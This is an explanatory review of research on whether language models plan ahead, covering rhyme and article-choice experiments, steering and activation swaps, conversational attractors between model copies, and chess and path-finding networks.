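In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment that most later work responds to. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that followed the line about the carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an auxiliary network called a transcoder to describe the model's computation in terms of 30 million features, which resemble the components of a sparse autoencoder. Jacopin reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and nowhere else in the prompt.

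Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed these features and injected one for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at each position in the prompt, but it changed the line's last word only at the line break. In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a feature for another word made Claude end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

The 70 per cent figure measures how reliably researchers can give Claude a plan, not how often Claude makes one itself. Without intervening, they found active planned-word features in about half of the poems. They suggested that the transcoder may miss some features or that Claude may not always plan.

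Maar and colleagues object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot examine. Jacopin adds that Anthropic's researchers did not publish how strongly they injected the features. In Jacopin's experiments, the most effective strength varied by a factor of 25 between cases. Later researchers studied open models, most of them probably much smaller than Claude.

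### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen first studied plans of a single word. They collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects to test the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "accountant"; 105 of the descriptions called for "an". Other tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after a small subtraction, and between the Spanish articles "el" and "la". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

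All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, which proves little, because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, even where "an" was correct. The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14B model got more than 80 per cent of them. The results for "is" were similar, except that the 8B model already made no mistakes. In Spanish, no model produced "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it.

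The small models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B model and a 32B model were better at matching the verb to the number, but when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, they often changed the number to suit it. After "is", for example, they tended to write "1" whatever the result of the subtraction. The small models continued with the right number even after the wrong verb.

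To find out whether the models used the noun when choosing the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the word "is" and promoted the later noun. They set these features to zero in cases that a model got right and multiplied them by five in cases that it got wrong. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which models tend to write by default. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

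The feature for "accountant" influences the output mostly through features for the article "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether noun features might instead raise the article's probability directly, by pointing in nearly the same direction as the article's output. They amplified the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, and the amplification lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

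This link depends on the context. Amplifying noun features in the middle of simple stories often led the models to write the noun, but seldom to put "a" or "an" in front of it. In the Spanish task, the models had few noun features, and changing them had little effect.

A test in Chinese worked better. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English puts "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that stopped just before the measure word. They then suppressed the models' features for the coming noun and injected those for a noun from another sentence. The models switched to the other noun's measure word in about 20 to 52 per cent of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that the English findings are peculiar to "a" and "an".

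When the 4B and 8B models failed to write "an", far fewer noun features were active than when they succeeded. Amplifying the features helped, so these models seem to have already had the connection from noun to article but lacked a strong enough representation of the noun at the right moment. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing puts little pressure on a model to develop a stronger one, because the correct "an" replaces a wrong "a" before the next prediction. They think reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure.

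### Couplets that rhyme without preparation

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

Hanna and Ameisen could trace how the rhyme came about in the larger models. The model starts the second line with little sign of where it will end. As it approaches the end, features that mark the last few words of a line of verse become active. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound, which makes a rhyming word more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features too early, models above the smallest size rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets chosen because they rhymed,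 suppressing the features reduced the rate of rhyming in the larger models from 100 per cent to below 20 per cent.

The models might still have used the rhyme earlier, even though this looks like well-timed improvisation. To test whether they had, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and injected features for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

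The changed wording did not necessarily prepare better for the new rhyme, so Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It found a suitable word about equally often for both. Steering had changed the line without making the new rhyme easier to reach, and they concluded that there was little backward planning.

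In a minority of couplets, the models did prepare for a word a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Injecting this feature into a story could turn "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night", and injecting a feature for "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of these interventions produced the word, kept the text coherent and changed the preceding words to suit it.

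### Steering toward another rhyme

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion with a simpler method, which they applied to 23 models from four families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They wrote prompts for ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ain" or "-ick", and averaged a model's activations at one position over 85 first lines from each family. To move a couplet from "-ick" to "-ain", they added the difference between the averages:

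steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

They added it at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line normally. Steering at the last word worked in every model, and in most it produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced its own. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

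The study's informative evidence about planning is in the words before the rhyme, since a model that improvises also needs a rhyming last word. One of the Gemma models had completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a rhyme in "-ight", it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues then applied their regeneration test, in which the model sees only the second line, with its last word removed. All 23 models supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to words from the new family about as often as ordinary lines led to words from theirs. They took this as evidence that implicit planning is universal in models of this kind, starting from 1 billion parameters.

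Some of this effect could come from subject matter. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line about darkness may end in "light" even if the model did not plan the word. Steering only partly rules out this explanation, because an average over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" may reflect a shared theme as well as a shared sound.

The regeneration test also measures something different from Hanna and Ameisen's test. Maar and colleagues hid the intended rhyme and tested whether the line still pointed toward it, while Hanna and Ameisen kept supplying the rhyme and tested whether the line helped any further. A line could hint at its rhyme strongly enough to beat chance when the model has no other information, but too weakly to matter when the model already has the target sound. Both results can therefore be correct, and together they suggest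 that most of these models prepare for their rhymes only weakly.

Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B attend to the end of the first line at every position in the second line, but usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second line. In one couplet, the unsteered model continued "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick", and the steered model continued it with "sun and rain". Copying the activations of these two heads from the steered run recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering in the four couplets they analysed. A model that writes "sun and" to reach "rain" has planned a phrase, though not necessarily the whole line.

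Steering also affected answers to questions. When the researchers steered models at the question mark from a noun such as "eye" toward one such as "heart", all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that even models that often choose the wrong article have the beginnings of a mechanism for choosing the right one.

### The line break and the last word

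Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's plan for the rhyme at the line break, and several groups have looked for one there in open models. The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the model's activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position before starting the next line.

Ma and Rui first checked that they were measuring something specific to verse. In ordinary text, their probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each word is. In couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better. In the largest models, these probes also did better than probes at the first word of the new line, which is hard to explain if the information accumulates as the model writes.

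Ma and Rui then swapped activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "silent doom" in one prompt and "silent dread" in the other. Both prompts continued with "when suddenly they", leaving the model to finish the second line. After a successful swap, the model completed the "doom" prompt with "heard a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread". The table gives the percentage of completions that rhymed with the other prompt's first line when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

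| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten other models they tested, the figure for the line break never exceeded 7 per cent. When they replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, swaps at the last word stopped working at around layer 30 of 62, just as swaps at the line break started working. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Copying only what passed through those heads produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, compared with 63 per cent for the best single-layer swap.

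Gemma-3-27B thus moves the rhyme to the line break and uses it there. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues found the same thing in this model by a different method. They also found evidence of backward planning, since steering at the line break affected how well the second line led up to its rhyme. The swaps do not show this, because Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme and their prompts already supplied the first few words of the second line.

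Jacopin's experiments on models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters show how an intervention can change a model's output without revealing a plan. In one experiment, the model had to write the fourth line of a poem, and Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the preceding line break. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the effect did not last. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the poem's original rhyme.

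The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 because some lines that began with "around" also ended with it or with a word like "found". This increase could be mistaken for evidence of planning. When Jacopin excluded lines containing the injected word, the number instead fell from 17 to 0.

In the test that replaced the line break's whole state, Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 attempts, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would have detected an effect of about 1.4 per cent. The line break's activations differed between the two poems, so they did contain information about the last word, but Gemma 2 2B apparently did not use it to choose its rhyme.

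### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Model and size | Intervention | Where it changed the rhyme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public | Inject a word feature | Line break | Plans the rhyme and the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Replace rhyme features | End of the first line, mainly at 8B and 14B | Forward planning, little backward planning |
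| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Add an average difference | Last word in all, line break clearly in two Gemma models | All plan, smaller models more weakly |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3, 27B | Swap activations | Last word, then line break | Uses a plan at the line break |
| Ma and Rui | 13 others, 0.6B to 70B | Swap activations | Last word | No plan in use at the line break |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Inject a word feature | Just before the rhyme | No plan recovered at the line break |
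| Jacopin | Gemma 2, 2B | Swap activations | Not at the line break | No plan recovered there |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B | Suppress word features | Just before the rhyme | Improvises |

Model size explains part of this pattern. Rhyming, article choice and measures of planning mostly improve as models grow, and the strongest negative results come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Nobody has yet established which aspect of the Gemma models' design or training accounts for the difference.

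Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Ma and Rui agree with Maar and colleagues that in Qwen3 and Llama, changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but changing the line break does not. Maar and colleagues call this planning because the activations at the last word affect both a rhyme many tokens later and the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui reserve the term "planning site" for positions where the network has gathered information about the future and relies on it, and they find none at the line break in these models.

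The methods also differ in what they can miss. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced which features had led to it. Jacopin searched a list of features for those that directly promote rhyming words, which favours features that act immediately before the word appears. Replacing the whole state of the line break avoids this bias, but leaves the last word of the previous line unchanged. A model could use that word to form a plan later, halfway through the new line for example, and every test at the line break would make it look as if it were improvising.

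The evidence for improvisation in Gemma 2 2B goes beyond a failure to find a plan in one place. Nainani and colleagues traced how the model ended the carrot couplet with "habit". Some components responded to sounds, and others to phrases about compulsion such as "had to grab". The components that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The model seems to have combined these clues at the last moment to produce a word that both rhymed and suited the subject. This evidence comes from a single couplet, and the same model does not always work this way.

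### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also ran their two tests on 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. They classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. The model switched between planning and improvising within a single exercise, sometimes from one token to the next, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which it would do.

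One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the solution must refer to that element with the number 1. A component for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The comma is useful only if a sorting rule follows, so this is the same kind of backward planning as choosing "an" because "accountant" will come next.

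In another exercise, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A component for the "2" affected the choice of the opening bracket, and suppressing that component led the model to write a different and incorrect program. This example is less convincing because the model abandoned the formula altogether, which shows that the component mattered but not that the model wrote the bracket to prepare for the "2".

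The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 exercises, the chance that all six would be planning exercises is about 1.3 per cent. But the planning exercises may also have been harder in other ways, and the researchers chose all the exercises because the tuned version could solve them.

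The base model sometimes planned and still failed. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had components for both the "2" of the correct formula and a minus sign, and it wrote 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it produced the correct formula. In an exercise that required sorting digits to form the largest number, the tuned model prepared to write "sort", while the base model prepared to write "max" and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the choice among plans but does not create the ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing "a" or "an", which fits this conclusion, though they were much worse at choosing "is".

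### Readable futures

Researchers who find information about later text in a model's activations do not always call it planning. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Koyena Pal and colleagues (2023) recovered later tokens from activations without claiming that the model planned, while Zhichen Dong and colleagues (2025) did claim that their story-writing models planned.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a probing experiment similar to Dong and colleagues' and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for another sentence that introduced a new animal. They then used a probe at the end of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. With Llama-3 8B, which both studies used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every layer but the first, much as in the original study.

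The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been relying on the information the probe found there, the other animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the original animal stayed. The sentences also showed no sign of preparation. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals.

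This experiment shows that a probe can succeed at a position that the model hardly depends on. It does not rule out a plan elsewhere, because the rest of the prompt kept its original activations, and the model could choose the same animal again from the story's first sentence. A later position might also hold a plan that the swap did not reach. Anyone who claims the model planned the animal would have to find such a position and show that changing its activations changes the story.

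Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, treat information about later output that can be read from a model's activations as a sign of planning. They asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of 60 random people, one after another, and measured how well the activations at each point predicted later guesses. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, they improved as the list grew, until they accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

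Yan and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model. A person's prompt differs slightly from the text a language model would produce, so the language model is at first uncertain what kind of response is called for, and its plan keeps changing. As its own output accumulates, the uncertainty falls and it keeps to its plan. If they are right, a probe early in a response could fail even though the language model had a plan at that point, because it later revised the plan.

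A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The researchers always took the most likely next token, which often makes a model's output loop. Guesses in a loop are easy to predict from the activations, just as the later numbers are when a model counts in twos, and neither requires a plan. The model was instructed to make each guess independent, but it may not have done so. Each regression for a fixed position also used more than 3,500 activations to fit only 69 sequences, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger sample. Changing the activations and checking whether the later guesses changed would help separate the two explanations.

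### How far ahead, and how many possibilities

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, how far ahead a model computed depended on the task. In an artificial grammar, where each token depends mostly on its neighbours, the information that early computation shared with later tokens fell quickly with distance. In path-finding, this shared information sometimes peaked beyond the first step, presumably because a sensible first step depends on where the path leads. It is therefore risky to generalise from couplets to models as a whole.

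The same researchers measured how much a model retains about a correct path it does not take. They divided the information the model's activations shared with that path by the information the activations shared with an irrelevant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations shared no more information with the correct alternative than with the irrelevant path.

| Training | Task | Ratio | Accuracy |
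|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | Short paths | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens at a time | Short paths | 6.29 | 88% |
| One token at a time | Long paths | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at a time | Long paths | 1.82 | 85% |

On short paths, the models clearly distinguished the unused correct path from the irrelevant one. On long paths they did so much less, though models trained on several tokens at a time had a somewhat higher ratio and much better accuracy. Keeping alternatives available may make a model better at finding long paths, or a more accurate model may have a better representation of the whole map, including the correct path it does not take. One could test this by removing the information about the unused path and checking whether the model becomes worse at choosing its own.

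## Cases where outcomes and steps give different answers

The two criteria often agree. A chess player who calculates a winning line and plays it is planning under both, and a stone that rolls down a hill and stops at no particular place is planning under neither. They can disagree about a process that keeps reaching the same end without aiming at it, a system that carries out what something else worked out earlier, or a system that looks far ahead although none of its parts does. They usually agree when nearly every step is correct but the outcome is wrong, though they may seem not to.

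### Conversations that end in the same place

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model. The copies had no task, only prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence, then moved on to profuse thanks and later to spiritual or poetic themes. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. In a sample of 200 conversations, every one contained the word "consciousness", about 96 times on average, and one contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

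Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who set up such conversations recalls a "surreal night" of reading transcripts that all went much the same way.

An observer who knew only the outcomes would have some reason to attribute a goal to the two copies, because their conversations reached the same themes by different routes, sometimes despite obstacles. In automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, about 13 per cent of interactions still reached this state within 50 turns. Under the step criterion, the copies planned this ending only if something in them represented it earlier and helped determine what they wrote.

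Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers an explanation, which it calls "just a theory", that needs no such representation. Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and a character like that may tend slightly to bring up consciousness and bliss. The tendency is too weak to show in an answer about flatworm genetics. But when two copies talk, each responds to text that already contains the other's bias, and adds a little more. Something similar happened when people asked ChatGPT to reproduce the same photograph hundreds of times, and small changes accumulated until the people in it had become racial caricatures.

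A toy calculation shows how little bias this takes. Let x measure how spiritual a message is, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each reply closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap:

next x = x + 0.05 · (1 − x)

A conversation that starts at x = 0 reaches 0.40 after ten replies and 0.95 after 60. Starting at 0.5 instead gives 0.98 after 60, so the starting value makes little difference by then. If a person writes every other message and halves x each time, x in the model's replies never rises above about 0.10. The rule uses only the latest message, and it converges as reliably as a ball settling in a bowl.

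One of Anthropic's results supports this explanation. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically after the philosophy and the thanks but before the spiritual part. If they had been steering toward the spiritual part, they would probably have kept talking until they got there. But having the option to stop could also have changed what the copies were aiming at.

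Later studies have found end states in other models, though not always the same one. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. Different models' debates began close together and moved apart, each into a region typical of its model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles and when the researchers repeated selected debates.

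Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score by dividing the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They took scores above 1 as a sign that the regions were separate, but the score can never be less than 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, so the plots and the repeated runs are better evidence than the scores.

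Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for spiritual bliss in conversations of 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached it within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The attractor therefore seems to depend on both the dialogue and the model, since these three models had the same kind of dialogue as the other four and usually ended up elsewhere. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest instead that it reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not the characteristics of a particular model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of later tests by Anthropic, the most common topic also differs between Claude models, with Claude Sonnet 4 most often discussing consciousness and Haiku 4.5 the conversation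 itself.

An experimenter could test whether the copies plan their ending by looking for a representation of it in the activations behind an early message, suppressing it, and checking whether the wording of that message changes. This would be harder than testing for a planned rhyme, because a general tendency toward warm, reflective language would also be active early and affect the wording. The experimenter would have to show that the representation was about where the conversation was going and not just its present tone.

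### Block's machine

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of that length in which one side's messages are all sensible replies to the other's. When a judge types message A, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second message, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block thought this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displayed would be that of its programmers.

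Suppose the machine often sets up a joke and delivers the punchline ten messages later, whatever the judge types in between. Judged by outcomes, it plans its jokes. Unlike the program in an earlier section that generated a walk from a probability table, it also stores the ending, because its list contains whole conversations. But judged by its steps, the machine does not plan, because the stored punchline does not affect its choice of the current message, B. If someone erased everything after B from every conversation on the list and left the list otherwise unchanged, the machine would still choose B with the same probability.

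The programmers did use the punchline. They put B on the list because they could see what it would lead to. One could therefore say that the planning in such a case is real but was done by the programmers.

### A chess network that copies a search program

Nobody could build Block's machine, but the network that Guez and colleagues imagined, trained to emulate a planner almost perfectly, is closer to something that exists. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the chess program Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations. An amortised policy has absorbed the results of earlier search or training and answers without searching.

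Ruoss and colleagues took about 530 million positions from 10 million online chess games. In each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction.

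| Player | Searches during play | Puzzles solved | Rating in a tournament of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | no | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's network alone | no | 95.9% | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | yes | 99.8% | 2711 |
| Leela | yes | 99.6% | 2858 |

The network earned a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. It could not have done this from memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position that was in the training data.

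The network is still not a near-perfect copy of its teacher. It is rated 412 points lower, so under the usual formula it would win only about 9 per cent of the points in a match between them. Its rating against other programs online was also much lower than its rating against people, possibly because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

Ruoss and colleagues' networks also had trouble finishing games they were winning. In one position, a smaller, 9-million-parameter version could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. The training data recorded every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, and the networks have no record of their previous moves, so a network might switch back and forth between two winning methods and complete neither. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves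 when the game was clearly won, so the ratings from online play include some help from a search program. A planner that gave no preference to faster wins might also keep switching methods, so this failure isn't conclusive evidence that the networks don't plan.

Ruoss and colleagues describe the network as unable to plan ahead explicitly, and attribute its success to good estimates of each move's value. That is accurate if it means that nobody programmed a search into the network, but it could have learned to do some look-ahead internally, as Leela's network did. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a deeper network can do more steps of the kind of repeated computation that search involves. When they compared small networks with the same number of parameters, those with two, four and 16 layers solved 54.7, 40.5 and 81.3 per cent of puzzles respectively, so depth is not a simple measure of look-ahead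 here.

Impressive moves leave the same uncertainty. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) presents a network that finds a famous king walk played by Nigel Short, and labels the example "long-term planning". The network may have computed where the king was going, or it may have rated each king move as good without computing the destination. Researchers could test this by changing the activations for squares further along the walk and checking whether the network still chooses the first king move.

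### Whose planning is it?

Some people would say that Stockfish did the planning behind the network's moves, just as the programmers of Block's machine did the planning behind its jokes. Stockfish compared possible continuations, and the network received only the results. Similarly, a visitor who follows a friend's written directions to the station gets there without planning the route.

The usual reply is that a system's history doesn't determine what it does now. A student who learned from a teacher how to calculate chess moves still calculates them. If training on Stockfish's estimates led the network to work out later positions for itself, it plans. A network that taught itself chess would not be planning if it had learned only to recognize good positions. This reply follows from the step criterion, which concerns what causes a step when the system takes it.

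The reply seems right about single steps, but earlier planning still counts in a sense. Suppose a woman compares driving with taking the train in January and decides on the train. In June she boards it without thinking. She is not planning at that moment, but she is carrying out her own plan. We could describe the chess network in the same way only if we counted the network, Stockfish and the training run as one system. People who disagree about where the planning took place may therefore have different systems in mind.

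Changing the rules can distinguish a copy from a planner. If pawns can no longer become queens, a search program given the new rule will take it into account immediately, while a network trained on the old game will continue to value pawns as before. A copy that is nearly perfect in ordinary chess can therefore fail a more demanding perturbation test. Guez and colleagues' question is hardest to answer for a copy that would also match the planner under all such changes. No behavioural test could separate the two, so the answer would depend entirely on whether planning is attributed by outcomes or by steps.

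### A transformer with a map in its weights

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied a case where researchers can see much of what the model has stored. They trained transformers on routes through a fixed set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each training example gives a start, a target and a route between them. The model then has to produce a route for a new start-target pair, one node at a time.

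A simple procedure solves the task with two tables. One lists which nodes are directly connected, and the other lists which nodes can reach each target. At each step, the procedure picks a node that is connected to the current node and can reach the target. The second table is a yes-or-no version of the function h from the walk that had to end at +2. It records whether the target can be reached from a node, but not how likely a random walk is to get there.

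Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer can carry out this procedure. They also analysed a simplified version of the model, in which the score of each possible next node k is

score(k) = M(present node, k) + V(target, k)

A higher score makes a node more probable. Training tends to make M high for connections that appear in the examples, and it makes V high for nodes that have appeared on the way to the same target. Wang and colleagues found close counterparts of both tables in the weights of trained, full one-layer transformers, most clearly for the smaller graphs. The models also directed almost all their attention to the target.

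The second table is incomplete because it contains only what appeared directly in the training routes. Suppose one route goes from A through B to C, and another from C through D to E. A also connects to a dead end, F. The model has to go from A to E. Both B and F are connected to A, but no training route to E passed through B, so neither table favors B over F. The model may even jump straight to D, which it associates with E. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was usually much lower when the model had to join pieces of different training routes like this, even in six-layer transformers.

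For familiar connections, the model reliably reaches its target from many starting points, so it passes a moderately difficult outcome test. It also meets a weak version of the step criterion, because the target affects every choice. But it appears to choose the next node using a stored association between that node and the target, without working out what lies beyond that node. The failures support this interpretation, because a system that worked forward from A could have combined the connections it had learned to reach E through B, C and D.

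### Right steps on the wrong arm

Wang and colleagues' models could store a map in their weights because the map never changed. In the path-star task, which Nagarajan and Bachmann designed to expose a weakness of next-token training, every problem has a new map. Each map is a graph with several arms extending from a central node. The model sees a shuffled list of connections, the central node and a target at the end of one arm. It has to write out the arm that leads to the target.

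Suppose there are five arms, each with four nodes beyond the centre, so there are 21 nodes and 20 connections. The centre is 7, the target is 5 and the correct arm is 7, 12, 3, 18, 5. A person can solve this by tracing the connections from 5 back to 7, then writing the nodes in reverse order.

During training, however, the model receives the correct earlier nodes before each prediction:

| Node to predict | Correct nodes supplied | What is enough to predict it |
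|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | trace back from 5 through 18 and 3 |
| 3 | 7, 12 | find the connection that begins at 12 |
| 18 | 7, 12, 3 | find the connection that begins at 3 |
| 5 | 7, 12, 3, 18 | find the connection that begins at 18 |

Only the first prediction requires the target. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the failure develops in two stages. The model first learns to look up the connection that begins at the latest node. This makes the last three predictions perfect, so they stop contributing to learning, and the model can then learn to trace an arm backwards only from predicting the first node. Instead, it memorises the first nodes of the training examples. On a new graph, it picks one of the five arms at random and follows it without a mistake, usually to the wrong end.

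Nagarajan and Bachmann call the lookup rule a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Oskar Pfungst showed in the early 1900s that the horse was responding to the questioner's posture, so it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The correct nodes supplied during training help the model in a similar way, but it no longer has them when it must write the path itself.

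When given the correct earlier nodes, the model predicts 80 per cent of the nodes correctly, since it gets the last three right and the first right one time in five. With nine nodes on each arm, the figure would be 91 per cent. In both cases, it would produce the correct arm only 20 per cent of the time. The model fails here because training did not produce an accurate predictor of the one token that involves a choice. As Nagarajan and Bachmann emphasise, the more usual problem of small mistakes adding up over a long sequence arises when a model has learned to predict the next token accurately but still makes occasional errors.

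Despite its high rate of correct steps, the model doesn't plan under either criterion. The step criterion depends on how a system produces its steps, not on how many of them are correct. The model doesn't use the target to choose the first node, and it needs only the latest node to choose each of the others. An experimenter could test this by changing the target in the prompt and checking whether the probabilities of the five first nodes change accordingly.

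The criteria do give different answers when a planner is wrong about the world. A driver who works out a route from an old map and arrives at a closed bridge has still planned the journey, and the small Gemma model that prepared for the wrong formula in a Python exercise also planned. Someone who holds the outcome criterion can accommodate these cases by considering a wider range of circumstances, since the driver would have arrived with a current map. The path-star model, by contrast, had all the information it needed and still chose at random.

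### When the path-star task becomes learnable

The path-star failure depends on details of the task. Nagarajan and Bachmann tried asking for the path in reverse, starting at the target, which leaves no choice to make because only one connection leads back from each node. They also found preliminary evidence that a model can learn the original task if training replaces the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, so the model must predict several nodes in advance.

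Frydenlund had already shown in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that ordinary training on true prefixes could succeed in some alternative settings. The models that succeeded on small graphs included a type that can read its input in both directions. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund tested models that read in one direction, as most language models do. These models failed the standard version of the task even on graphs with nine nodes. They did much better when the connections of each arm appeared in order, though still mixed with those of other arms.

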